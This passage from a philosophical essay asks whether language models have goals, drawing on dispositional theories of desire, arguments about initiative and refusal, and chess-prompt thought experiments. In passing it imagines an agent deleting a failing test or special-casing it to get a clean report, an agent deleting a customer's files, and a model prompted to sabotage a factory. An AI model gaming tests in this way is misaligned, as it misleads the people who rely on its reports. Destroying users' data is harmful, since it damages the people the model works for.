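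Some human cases are also a problem for this view. In Dennis Stampe's example, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. The belief makes him nervous, and the nerves make him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, yet he doesn't want one. Something similar could happen in a language model. A base model may play badly when the earlier moves suggest a bad player, because it predicts bad moves. It would then tend to lose without having the goal of losing. One could test for that goal by changing which moves lose. A system that aimed to lose would switch to the new losing moves, whereas one that was imitating a weak player would keep making a weak player's mistakes and might win by accident.

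### The Weather Watchers

The examples so far suggest that a disposition to act is not enough for having a goal. Galen Strawson argued in *Mental Reality* (1994) that desire does not require one either. He imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent and sentient creatures who live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions and desires, and may long for the sun to come out, but they have no disposition to act at all.

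The example worries even people who disagree with Strawson. According to *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a blog post on a paper by Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, they hold that desire is a disposition to act but seem to find this example particularly troublesome. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the example succeeds against the action-based theory but questions Strawson's further claim that wanting is bound up with pleasure.

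*Whimsical Desires* (Milligan, 2007) describes a man whose best friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is just water. The man has no interest in the substance, but he wants it to be water so that his friend will be right. He knows that nothing he does could make any difference. He may not even feel frustrated, so there is no reason to expect him to pace about or stare at the night sky.

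A defender can reply that the man is still disposed to act, because he would act if he believed that some action would help. Milligan thinks this reply includes too much in the disposition's trigger. He adopts Strawson's rule that the trigger may not include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the opera, because it would applaud if somebody first arranged it into a person. Milligan adds that the trigger may not include a change in what someone thinks desirable. Gandhi might have committed murders if he had come to think murder desirable, but he had no disposition to murder. At most, he would have acquired one under certain conditions.

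These rules matter for a stored model. A file of weights differs from the heap of chemicals because the heap lacks the entire organisation of a person, whereas the weights already contain what training put there and need only a computer and an input. The comparison therefore doesn't show that loading and prompting the weights is what makes an agent of them. The rule about Gandhi has more force. If a model would try to sabotage a factory only after a prompt told it that sabotage was its purpose, then before the prompt it had no standing goal of sabotage and was only disposed to acquire one. Milligan reports that Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, considered it a quibble to distinguish having a disposition from being disposed to form it. Milligan replies that the distinction matters a great deal when we judge character, since someone who would become cruel under bad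 influence is at worst weak, while someone who is already cruel is corrupt.

Milligan also forbids triggers that change a person's beliefs about which actions would work. This seems too strict. A traveller who wants a doctor but doesn't know where to find one will go to the clinic as soon as somebody points it out, and it would be strange to say she acquired the disposition to go there only when she learned the way. An agent that receives search results or error messages can likewise change what it does next in pursuit of a goal it already had.

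The Weather Watchers example challenges the claim that every desire involves a disposition to act. The reply to the inactivity reading relies only on the converse, that having the right dispositions is enough for having a goal. "Goal" is also narrower than "desire" in ordinary speech. A Weather Watcher may want sunshine, but we would hardly call sunshine its goal if it would do nothing to get it even when it could. Strawson would still object, because he thinks that desire requires consciousness. On his view, a model without consciousness would want nothing, however it behaved.

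### Explanation and feeling

If a goal is just a disposition, it may describe what a system does without explaining it. Saying that an agent deleted a failing test because it is disposed to delete failing tests is no better than saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, an explanation Molière mocked doctors for giving.

Some goal attributions also predict what an agent will do in other circumstances. If the observer says that the agent deleted the test because it aims to get a clean report by any available route, we can expect that an agent locked out of the test file will look for another way to get one, perhaps by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An agent that deleted the test because it thought the file was left over from an old version would not. The attribution has content because it could be false, and it connects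 actions that look unrelated.

Even if a goal is a disposition to act, the disposition may not cause the actions. Many philosophers would say they are caused by its basis, the inner state that underlies it, and in the Encyclopedia's treatment of standing desires, that basis is the desire. Owens (2014) rejects this. He defends a wide theory with roots in Ryle, denies that we ascribe dispositions by picking out particular inner states, and thinks it a mistake to treat the mind as a causal system at all. On his view, a goal still makes sense of what someone does, but nobody should expect to find it by looking inside them. The disagreement has practical consequences for language models because researchers can look inside them. If one structure in the network produced all the agent's ways of getting a clean report, it would be natural to identify that structure with the goal. If each way had a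 separate source, a follower of Owens could still speak of a single goal, but many others would call it a collection of habits.

*Desire* (Pettit, 1998) describes a tradition that characterises desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, without requiring any particular feeling. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini side with this tradition for two reasons. First, someone could conceivably act purely from duty and take no pleasure in it, yet still want to do what duty required. Second, if intelligent aliens arrived, we could probably learn what they wanted while remaining unsure whether they felt anything.

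The case of the aliens shows that we would attribute desires before settling the question about feeling. It is less clear that we would keep attributing them if we learned that the aliens felt nothing. Chris Heathwood separates two senses of wanting that may explain the disagreement. In the first, a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to get, while in the second he wants only what genuinely appeals to him. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees, although he has no interest in music or news or even in breaking the silence. He wants the radios on in the first sense but not in the second.

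Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that even genuine attraction might depend on how a desire arises, so that an agent is attracted to an action if it arrives at it by reasoning from its basic goals. Someone who thinks attraction must be felt will not accept this. But even on a theory that requires feeling, a sleeping person keeps her desires, because she is still disposed to feel pleasure when she wakes. If a model lacks desires on such a theory, it lacks them during sessions as well as between them.

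### What defenders add

Defenders of the dispositional theory respond to the thermostat and stutter examples by adding requirements for a disposition to count as a goal. One requirement is that the system can reach the outcome by different means. An agent that has to get a program to pass its tests might correct a formula, replace a faulty library or rewrite the whole function, depending on what is wrong. The thermostat can only switch the heating on and off, so it has no other way to warm the room if the boiler breaks.

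A system with a goal should also detect when it is off course and correct itself. A party planner who hears that a guest can't come on Tuesday may move the party or invite someone else. Repeating an action is not enough, since a fly that keeps hitting a window pane is persistent but corrects nothing. Correction alone doesn't show that a system has a rich goal either, because even a thermostat corrects the temperature.

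Most obviously, the thermostat lacks sensitivity to information. It responds only to the reading from one sensor, so telling it that a window is open would make no difference. An agent can use information in many forms, such as a log file, a remark from a user or the absence of an expected reply. This sensitivity is especially clear when the information is false. If an agent reads a false report that a server is down and sends its request to another server, it does what would have served its goal if the report had been true. This behavior fits the pattern in Stalnaker's definition, and a mere tendency to use the first server would not produce it.

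All of these come in degrees, so there is no sharp line at which goals begin. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a spectrum of behavioural complexity with microbes near one end and adult humans at the other. They place self-driving cars far from the human end and the Smallville characters very close to it. The characters' placement is generous, because they existed only in a small simulated town, and an agent that is flexible with one kind of task may be rigid with another. But an agent can vary its means, correct its mistakes and respond to new information throughout a session, even if it needed a prompt to begin.

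## Whether an agent must start its own actions

Someone who holds the initiative reading can grant that a model varies its means, corrects its mistakes and uses new information once a session is under way. Their objection is to how the session begins. A woman gets up from her chair because she has thought of something to do, whereas a language model does nothing until it receives an input, and then it has to respond. If this difference separates agents from instruments, flexible behaviour after the prompt isn't enough to make a model an agent.

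### The start-button factory

Calderonio defends this view with the car factory that waits for a person to press its start button. After each press, the robots assemble, paint and test a car, and they can't stop until they finish it or fail. In one scenario, everything goes to plan, and it seems reasonable to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for the car. In the other, a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute out of other parts and build a working car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio says the robots only executed a program that could adapt from the beginning, even though they may seem to have decided to adapt.

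A car factory may seem too narrow to stand for a general-purpose model, so he also imagines a factory that can make any object a person asks for. The button in this factory both starts the machinery and specifies what to make.

Calderonio answers the objection that people respond to triggers too by saying that an organism will act even without a trigger and can override the ones it receives. A man whose alarm wakes him every morning can still stay in bed, so the alarm doesn't start his actions the way the button starts the factory. If a programmer made the factory ignore the button at random, Calderonio thinks the refusal would express the programmer's will, not the factory's. He also rejects the idea that users delegate tasks to an AI system, because a delegate has to be able to turn the task down. He doesn't think the unplanned abilities that sometimes emerge in larger models change his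 conclusion. Children surprise their parents too, but they eventually stop depending on them, while a model needs an input for every operation no matter how capable it becomes.

These replies combine two requirements, that an agent can start its own actions and that it can refuse to act. A lawn sprinkler on a timer starts by itself but can't refuse. A butler who acts only when called, but sometimes declines a request, seems much more like an agent than the sprinkler does.

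Calderonio's main concern is responsibility. He argues that the person who presses the button makes the last human decision that contributes to any harm, and should answer for it. He could be right even if the machine had goals. If someone opens a gate for a dog she knows to be vicious, she is responsible for the bite, but that doesn't mean the dog had no goals.

### Pro-activeness and activity from within

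In the 1990s, computer scientists made initiative part of the definition of an agent. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey that shaped the field's vocabulary, lists four properties of an agent in the weak sense. Such an agent operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it, and is pro-active, meaning it shows "goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative".

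They illustrate the idea with an imaginary digital assistant. When an email arrives accepting its user's paper for a conference, the assistant begins looking for cheap travel "without prompting". Nobody has told it to do this, but the email triggers the search. They therefore seem to count an action as initiative if it is useful and nobody requested it, even if an event triggered it. A language model connected to an inbox could be pro-active in this sense even though the email was its prompt.

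Some biologists also require an agent to initiate its actions internally, at least to some degree. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) include this requirement, which they call endogenous activity, among eight criteria for saying that a whole system, and not just some part of it or something in its surroundings, causes what it does. They regard a system without endogenous activity as a stimulus-response machine driven by its environment.

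They draw their evidence from many kinds of animal. Circuits called central pattern generators spontaneously produce the rhythms that animals use to walk, swim and fly. People in sensory deprivation start to hallucinate. Brain imaging suggests that task-specific activity is typically only 1 or 2 per cent of the background activity in the relevant areas, so a resting brain uses almost as much energy as one working hard. On this view, an input adjusts a process that is already running. In IAI's *Life, agency, and the evolution of free will*, Kevin Mitchell extends the point to bacteria, describing a bacterium as "constantly active – indeed, pro-active". He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that he understands agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own.

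A language model fails this criterion between prompts, and during a session it stays active only because software keeps feeding it text. But Potter and Mitchell introduce the criterion to rule out systems whose behaviour one could predict from outside events alone, and a model's behaviour also depends on its weights. Two models that receive the same request to fix a bug may edit different files because their weights differ. The model therefore does much to determine what happens, even though it doesn't start the process.

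The biological evidence also shows that organisms are always active, but not that all of this activity has an aim. When researchers remove a lamprey's spinal cord and put it in a dish with the right chemicals, the cord generates the rhythm of swimming by itself, though it presumably has no goal of getting anywhere.

Other biologists reject the wider programme that Potter and Mitchell's work belongs to. *Biological agency* examines the claim that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms, and calls it "theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology". One could accept this criticism and still agree that brains are always active, because the dispute is about whether that activity makes organisms a special kind of cause.

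### Why now, and why this

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause that the phrase "the prompt caused it" conflates. A triggering cause explains why something happened when it did, while a structuring cause explains why the trigger had that effect and not another. In an example from *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004), moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

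*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes a friend's garage door that suddenly opens on a warm day. The heat has bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. This explains why the door opened at that moment, but not why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. The friend may have done it to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke.

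A rat can learn to press a lever when a light comes on. The light triggers the pressing, and the rat's history of rewards explains why the light leads to pressing instead of grooming. Dretske counts the pressing as the rat's own behaviour because the important cause of the movement is a state inside the rat. If an experimenter pushed the rat's paw onto the lever, the movement would not be the rat's behaviour. By this test, what a model does after a prompt is the model's behaviour, because the prompt has its effect only through processing inside the network.

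An engineer wired the thermostat, so its structure reflects somebody else's purposes. In the rat, rewards strengthened the link between an internal signal and a movement because the signal indicated that the light was on. A model's training is closer to the rat's. Developers choose what to reward, as the experimenter does, but an algorithm makes the individual connections. This similarity doesn't give a model human-like aims. Lockery and Stich also think Dretske's account is a poor guide to human thought, even if it suits some animal learning.

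The distinction affects how to read an incident report. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files just after receiving a message about disk space. The message explains the timing. If four other models leave the files alone after the same message, the weights of the model that deleted them largely explain the deletion. But prompts can also shape how a model responds to later messages. If the system prompt told the model to delete old files whenever space ran low, that instruction explains much of why the message led to the deletion.

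Being triggered also differs from being bound to the stimulus. *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (Silvers, 1989) summarises Jerry Fodor's 1986 argument that paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, don't have mental representations. Some creatures respond selectively only to properties that figure in laws, such as the brightness of a light, while others also respond to properties that don't, such as being a crumpled shirt. No law relates crumpled shirts as such to anything a sense organ detects, so Fodor thought a creature that could pick them out must represent them. A person who notices a crumpled shirt is still responding to light from it, but isn't bound to the stimulus as a paramecium is.

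A language model seems to fall on the same side of Fodor's line as a person. The words "Great, another meeting" may be sarcastic or sincere, and a model can respond to them differently depending on what came earlier in the conversation. Silvers argues that counterexamples leave Fodor's argument inconclusive. A sceptic could also object that the model responds only to numbers standing for tokens, but a brain similarly receives only nerve signals.

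*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* (2026) uses a stricter notion of freedom from stimuli, taken from Descartes by way of Noam Chomsky. In 1959 Chomsky criticised B. F. Skinner's account of speech as responses to stimuli, arguing that psychologists can't say which stimulus controlled a remark until they hear it. A person looking at a painting might identify it as Dutch, complain that it clashes with the wallpaper or bring up last year's holiday. The paper argues that this difficulty doesn't arise for language models, because the input is easy to identify and an output always follows. It extends the argument to agent loops, even when an action comes long after the input. On this view a model is impelled to act, while a person is only inclined to. The paper accepts that a model can disprove a mathematical conjecture, but counts this as productivity, the ability to build new structures,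 rather than creativity.

Chomsky's difficulty was in predicting which words a speaker would choose, which is harder than predicting that a prompt will produce some output. An observer who sees only the prompt often can't predict a model's exact words any better than a person's. Someone who also has the weights can calculate the probability of every possible next token, which nobody can do for a human speaker. This may reflect a difference in freedom, or only that neuroscientists can't yet read a brain in as much detail as engineers can read a model's weights. The paper doesn't rule out the second possibility, because it leaves open whether science will one day explain ordinary speech.

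### People who seldom act unless prompted

If goals required initiative, people who lost their initiative would lose their goals. *Pure Psychic Akinesia with Bilateral Lesions of Basal Ganglia* (1984), by Dominique Laplane and colleagues, describes three patients who lost almost all initiative after toxic brain damage. Scans showed lesions on both sides of the brain in the basal ganglia, which help select and start actions. The patients had little or no difficulty moving, and their intellectual function was normal. They did almost nothing when left alone, but became active when somebody stimulated them.

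Neurologists now call this auto-activation deficit. In a 2006 review, Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois treat it as the most severe of three kinds of apathy. Its distinctive sign is that patients don't start actions on their own but respond relatively normally to requests from others. Some patients say their minds are empty when nobody is talking to them.

Liane Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting Force from Money*, tested thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit using a handgrip that measured force. When told how hard to squeeze, the patients did as well as thirteen people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. In another task, participants could win varying amounts of money by squeezing. The Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for larger sums, but those with auto-activation deficit did not. Their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, still responded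 to the amount at stake, so they seem to have registered that some sums were worth more.

These cases show that someone can understand a task and carry it out intelligently without having been able to start it, but the patients may not have kept all their goals. Squeezing on request shows that a patient can squeeze, and perhaps that he is willing to cooperate, but not that he wants the money. The skin response suggests that the money still matters to him in some way. He may have lost the desire on a theory that equates wanting with a disposition to act, but kept it on one that emphasises feeling. To find out what such a person still wants, a doctor has to look at more than how often he acts unprompted.

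Unprompted action isn't always a sign of a goal, either. Two of Laplane's three patients had repetitive habits that resembled compulsions. Nobody prompted these habits, but we learn less from them about what the patients cared about than we would from a good answer to a question.

The comparison with a language model fails in an important respect. These patients developed whatever preferences they kept while they could still act on them unprompted. A model never had such a period, so it could not have kept any goals from one. The patients' brains also remained active when they sat still.

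Healthy people sometimes deliberately leave the start of an action to a cue. They can do this with what the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer called an "implementation intention", a plan of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". In one of his experiments with Veronika Brandstätter, students agreed to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve and send it in soon afterwards. About three quarters of those who had also decided exactly when and where to write it did so on time, compared with about a third of the others.

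Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). On average, people with a plan scored 0.65 standard deviations higher than people without one (*d* = 0.65). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Gollwitzer and a colleague found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome.

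These plans appear to work partly because the cue starts the action with little further thought. A man who has decided to take his pill when he sees his toothbrush no longer needs to remember it at the right moment, because seeing the toothbrush triggers the action. He still has the goal of staying healthy, and the plan helps him because he has it. Sheeran and Gollwitzer's other work suggests that such plans do little for people whose goal is weak.

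For this reason the analogy can't show that a model has goals. The man who uses his toothbrush as a cue to take his pill already wanted something and chose the cue to help him get it. A model may respond to a prompt without having wanted anything or chosen the cue. An agent that writes a plan early in a session and carries out a step when a test result comes in looks more like the man, but the user has usually supplied the task.

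### The power to refrain

Calderonio's requirement that an agent can refuse resembles the older idea of a two-way power. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Do Animals Have Free Will?* contrasts two-way powers with one-way powers. Copper sulphate's power to dissolve in water is one-way because, under the right conditions, it must dissolve. A person who can raise her arm can also refrain, and it is up to her which she does. Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, defends the view that all agency involves two-way powers, using examples such as standing up or remaining seated. Maria Alvarez has defended a similar view of human agency.

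An agent can have a two-way power without creating the occasion for using it. A guest may not think about wine until the host offers some, but it is still up to her whether to drink it. A system that acted only when prompted could therefore have two-way powers if it could also withhold its response.

Critics of two-way powers pose a dilemma about a person who can either raise an arm or refrain. If a single description covers both, the person has one ordinary power with varied results, just as someone who can cry on Monday or Tuesday doesn't have two powers of crying. If none does, the person may have two one-way powers. One reply, which goes back to Aristotle, is that a doctor can use the same knowledge to heal or to harm, and the doctor's reasoning unites the two uses by determining which occurs.

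Language models refuse requests every day. A model asked for help making a nerve agent will usually decline and may say why, although its network has to run to produce even a refusal. Similarly, someone who hears a question in her own language can't choose not to understand it, but she can choose not to answer. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation in extreme cases of persistent abuse. Ending a conversation is closer to walking away than refusing a request is, but it is still an output in response to a message.

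Whether refusals show a two-way power depends on how strictly the power is defined. Steward requires that acting and refraining both really be open at the time, and that the agent settle which one happens. Suppose a model refuses the same request in 60 runs out of 100. Both outcomes are possible on each run, but a random draw decides between them, so the model doesn't seem to settle which one happens. If an engineer removes the randomness, the model gives the same answer every time and only one course is open, so it seems to fail Steward's test in that case too.

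Under a weaker test, a system would have to act when there is good reason to and refrain when there is good reason not to. A model could pass by telling a nurse the highest safe dose of a drug and refusing to tell a user who adds that the drug is for a neighbour he hates. Calderonio's factory can't pass, because its robots can't stop. Wooldridge and Jennings quote a passage in which Yoav Shoham describes a light switch as a very cooperative agent. The switch can't pass either, because it does the same thing whatever anyone's reasons are.

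Steward's test is the better one for free agency, but it excludes too much as a test for goals. If it turned out that physical laws fixed everything people do, nobody would pass the test, but people would still try to catch trains and bring up their children. One can accept Steward's account of agency and still hold that a thing could have goals without being an agent in that sense.

Calderonio would say that even a well-judged refusal comes from the developers. This reply works better against a random "if" clause, which a programmer writes in full, than against a refusal produced by training, because nobody wrote a rule for the case of the neighbour and the drug. He can still say that training put the tendency there, but that is the borrowed-aims objection, which would apply equally if the model started its own sessions.

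Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), also thinks that things must be "up to" an agent. He argues that ChatGPT doesn't produce meaningful text alone, since it needs a user to choose the prompt and judge the result. The agent that writes the text is a partnership between the user and ChatGPT, with the user in charge. This describes two hours of drafting a letter with a chatbot quite well, but it fits less well when a person types one instruction and looks at the result a week later.

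### Agents as policies

In decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, every agent responds to input by definition. Let *o*ₜ be what the agent observes at step *t* and *a*ₜ what it then does. The history up to that point is

*h*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *o*ₜ),

and the agent's policy π gives a probability π(*a* | *h*ₜ) for each action *a* it might take next. A language model fits this description if the prompts are observations and its outputs are actions. So does a fox, a chess player or a company director. (In some versions the agent moves first, but it then has a policy for the empty history.)

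Initiative can still appear in the mathematics, as what a policy does when nothing has happened. Write ∅ for an observation with no news in it, such as the tick of a clock. A purely reactive policy always waits after such an observation:

π(wait | *h*ₜ) = 1 whenever *o*ₜ = ∅.

Suppose someone tells an office assistant on Monday morning that a report is due on Friday, and after that the assistant receives only an hourly clock signal. A reactive assistant waits for the next message. An assistant that starts drafting on Wednesday, after 48 signals and no new messages, shows initiative, but both assistants follow a policy that maps their history to an action.

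Even when a person has a private train of thought, one can write her actions as a function of the history of her observations. Suppose her mental state *m*ₜ develops according to *m*ₜ = *f*(*m*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) and determines what she does. Her state may change a great deal over an hour of empty observations, but her starting state and the sequence of observations still determine *m*ₜ, so the function can leave *m* out. If chance affects her thinking, the function gives the probability of each action.

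Potter and Mitchell could fairly object that the formalism leaves out what interests them, which is what makes the agent compute at each step. It simply assumes that time moves from one step to the next. Living cells drive the computation in an animal, while outside software drives it in a model. The formalism therefore can't refute the view that an agent must start its own actions. It does show that "it only responds to input" is true of anything one can model as an agent, so the claim has to be about who or what triggers the steps that bring no new input.

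### Clocks, inboxes and long tasks

Engineers can easily set a clock to prompt a system. In January 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users schedule prompts for later, and in September it introduced Pulse, which did research overnight based on a user's earlier chats and presented the results in the morning. Events can also serve as prompts. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* mentions companion robots for older people, which may act when their sensors detect a particular event, such as a person moving.

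The paper also discusses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The agents produced more than 120,000 posts within days, including discussions of forming a union and a religion called Crustafarianism. People had to register their agents and direct them to post, and a "heartbeat" function prompted each agent at intervals to take part. The paper concludes that the posts remained responses to identifiable inputs, though a visitor might have thought the agents were joining in whenever they felt like it.

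A single instruction can also lead to a long series of actions. *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how sixteen copies of a Claude model wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines over two weeks. A simple loop started a new session with the same instructions whenever one ended. There were nearly 2,000 sessions, and Carlini mostly let the model choose which problem to work on next. He had chosen the overall task, but most of the sessions ran with no person present.

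These systems cast doubt on Calderonio's claim that a model depends on a human for every operation. A human set up the clock or the loop, which may be enough to make that person responsible for the results, but each later operation depends only on some input arriving.

Scheduled prompts also provide a test of the initiative requirement. Suppose a model has no goals, and someone adds a line of code that sends it the message "It is 9 o'clock" every morning. The code changes neither the model's weights nor how it tends to respond to a given prompt. If the model lacked goals only because it needed a human request to start, the code would give it goals. Just as a car factory wouldn't gain an interest in cars if a clock started it instead of a person, it is hard to believe that the model would gain goals this way.

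A defender of the requirement will probably say that starting on a timer doesn't count as initiative, because real initiative has to come from the agent's own concerns. This is plausible, but it means we have to know whether a system has concerns before we can say whether it shows initiative. We then can't conclude that a model has no concerns just because it waits for a prompt.

A timer can still affect what a whole system pursues. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room, starts up periodically to check the floor for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. They see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent, though a very limited one. The timer matters because a machine that checked only once wouldn't keep the floor clean. But the dust sensor and its controls determine what the machine keeps doing,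 since with the timer alone it would only start up at intervals.

The same is true of a language model with a clock. If engineers add a file with the instruction "keep the inbox empty", the model, file and clock together may clear the inbox every day for a year, which the model alone would not do. The clock makes the pursuit last, and the file specifies what to pursue. Many scheduled prompts do both, like the button of Calderonio's universal factory, because the message that starts the model also specifies what to check.

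Some agent software lets a model schedule its own next session. An agent waiting for a delivery might schedule a prompt for three o'clock to check whether the parcel has come. That prompt results from the agent's earlier behaviour, much as an alarm clock rings because someone set it the night before. If a user asked the agent to track the parcel, the scheduled session still serves that request. If nobody asked, the schedule doesn't explain why the agent chose to check on a parcel.

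## Having a goal and being ready to take one up

An agent that tracks a parcel for a user is pursuing a goal, at least if goals are dispositions to bring things about. It is less clear whether the model had that goal before the request or was only ready to take it up. The borrowed-aims reading depends on this distinction, which philosophers first drew for beliefs.

### Retrieving a belief and forming one

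Beliefs, like desires, can be standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* gives some everyday examples, such as that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A woman who knows that her brother's birthday is in March still believes it while she is thinking about lunch. If someone asks her whether her kitchen table is lighter than the Eiffel Tower, she will say yes as quickly as she would name the month of his birthday, though she has presumably never considered the question.

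In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi argued that cases like these differ. The woman has a dispositional belief about the birthday, because she only has to retrieve it from memory. She had only a disposition to believe the claim about the table, and the question led her to form a new belief. Some philosophers would say that she believed it tacitly all along, since it follows so obviously from her other beliefs. That reply is much less plausible when the belief is less obvious. For example, a juror who will find tomorrow's evidence convincing does not believe today that the defendant is guilty.

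The same distinction applies to goals. A man who has just drunk a litre of water would want water if he were thirsty, but he doesn't want any now and will walk past a fountain without stopping. When he gets thirsty, he will have a new goal. A woman who has wanted to see Lisbon for years, by contrast, already has her goal when she comes across an advertisement for cheap flights. She may book one within a minute, but the advertisement only gave her an opportunity to pursue that goal.

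A prompt could work in either way. "Win this game" seems to affect a model as thirst affects the man, since the model was no more inclined to win than to lose before the prompt. But if the model has aimed all along to give users what they ask for, the prompt works like the advertisement, and the model learns from it how to get something it already wanted. On Audi's distinction, a model that pursues whatever anyone tells it to could therefore already have a goal or only be ready to take one up, and its obedience alone doesn't show which.

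### One chess position and four prompts

Suppose a user describes a chess position in which the model's bishop can take the user's undefended queen. The user pastes the same description into four new sessions.

In one session, the user tells the model to win. It takes the queen, then works towards checkmate, adjusting its attack to whatever defence the user tries. In another, the user tells it to lose, so it leaves the queen alone and starts exposing its own king. When the user asks for a poem about the position, the model writes one and makes no move. In the last session, the user describes the position but makes no request. The model probably says that the queen is in danger and asks what the user wants to do.

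The outcome the model works towards changes completely from one session to the next, but its knowledge of chess stays the same. It needs that knowledge even when it is trying to lose, because a model that couldn't see that the queen was free might take it by accident. Its English, its manner and the things it refuses to do also stay the same. If the user had asked for a poem threatening the opponent's family, the model would probably have declined in any of the four sessions.

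The model also consistently does something useful with whatever it receives. This tendency looks more like a goal than knowledge of chess does, but it may depend on the dialogue format in which chat software presents the user's words. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, cite early evidence from Marks and colleagues that post-trained models behave much like base models outside this format. They may produce blocks of formatted data that make no sense as an attempt to help.

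### Nothing but readiness

The simplest account of the four sessions is that the model has knowledge and abilities but no goals, only a readiness to adopt the ones it is given. Goldstein and Levinstein take this possibility seriously even for coding agents, because the desires observers attribute to them are "parasitic on explicit instructions". They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that post-training creates shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. On this view, pre-training, post-training, the system prompt and the user all influence an agent's behaviour at once, and nothing ranks these influences to form a single set of aims.

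Murray Shanahan and others have raised the related objection that slightly rewording a prompt can make a model behave very differently. A system with a goal should pursue the same outcome even when it changes its methods. If a model attacked with determination when told "Try to beat me" but resigned when told "Let's see you win", it would be hard to say that it had the goal of winning in either case. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

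Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, extend the objection to agents with memory files and tools. They argue that an observer must be able to distinguish an agent from its surroundings and recognise it later, and that the agent must behave consistently enough for its aims to be identifiable. In their view, a language model's statelessness, randomness and sensitivity to phrasing make this difficult. Feeding earlier text back in helps, but the agent's persistence then depends on whoever edits that text, since the agent may abandon a commitment if a summary leaves it out.

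These points don't count equally against the system having goals. A standing goal in the weights would not need a record of past sessions, and a tendency can be probabilistic. Sensitivity to irrelevant wording is a stronger objection, but it comes in degrees, and researchers can measure it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest varying the prompts given to game-playing models to see whether their strategies stay consistent.

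Goldstein and Levinstein discuss one study that comes close to this. Mei and colleagues (2024) had chatbots play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. An older ChatGPT model tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but it tended to ask for less as responder after it had been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein see these changes as a sign that models can reason about other players. The changes might equally be a mild case of instability, because having played the other role doesn't alter what any offer is worth.

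Even if a stored model is only ready to take up a goal, this account leaves out what happens once a prompt arrives. When the man becomes thirsty, he wants water. Likewise, on the dispositional theory, a model that has been told to win and meets each new defence with a new attack has an active goal.

A goal supplied by a prompt can be a real goal of the system for as long as it lasts, though a sceptic may say that it still belongs to the user. A soldier whose commander orders him to hold a bridge is in a similar position. He would have guarded a barn just as readily, and he will leave as soon as the commander tells him to. But when his ammunition runs low he blocks the road with a lorry, and when fog comes down he moves closer to the bank. It would be odd to say that only the commander has the goal of holding the bridge.

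The soldier has reasons for obeying, such as loyalty, pay or fear of a court martial. Perhaps an order gives him a goal only because it connects with something he already cares about. If this is true in general, a prompt can give a model a goal only if the model also has a more general aim that following prompts would serve.

### The chat game and other general aims

The philosopher Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, proposes such an aim. He adopts a theory that is generous to machines, on which a system has the beliefs and desires that an observer needs to attribute to it in order to predict it, and no others. (He takes the theory from Daniel Dennett.)

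Frankish tried it out by asking ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, a series of questions about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. ChatGPT answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It also said that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a reader who wanted to visit the town where her favourite author married should go there. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. The belief was not perfectly stable, since ChatGPT put the wedding in Paris on another trial, but Frankish concludes that models of this kind have millions of beliefs.

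Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires to a language model. People inform and warn one another because they are social creatures whose needs depend on cooperation, but a language model has no needs that it could meet by informing anyone. Still, it must have some motive for its words to count as actions. To identify one, Frankish considers a chess computer. A human opponent has to predict its moves by asking what it wants to capture, but the computer doesn't play for fun or to pass the time. The simplest motive to attribute to it is a desire to play chess.

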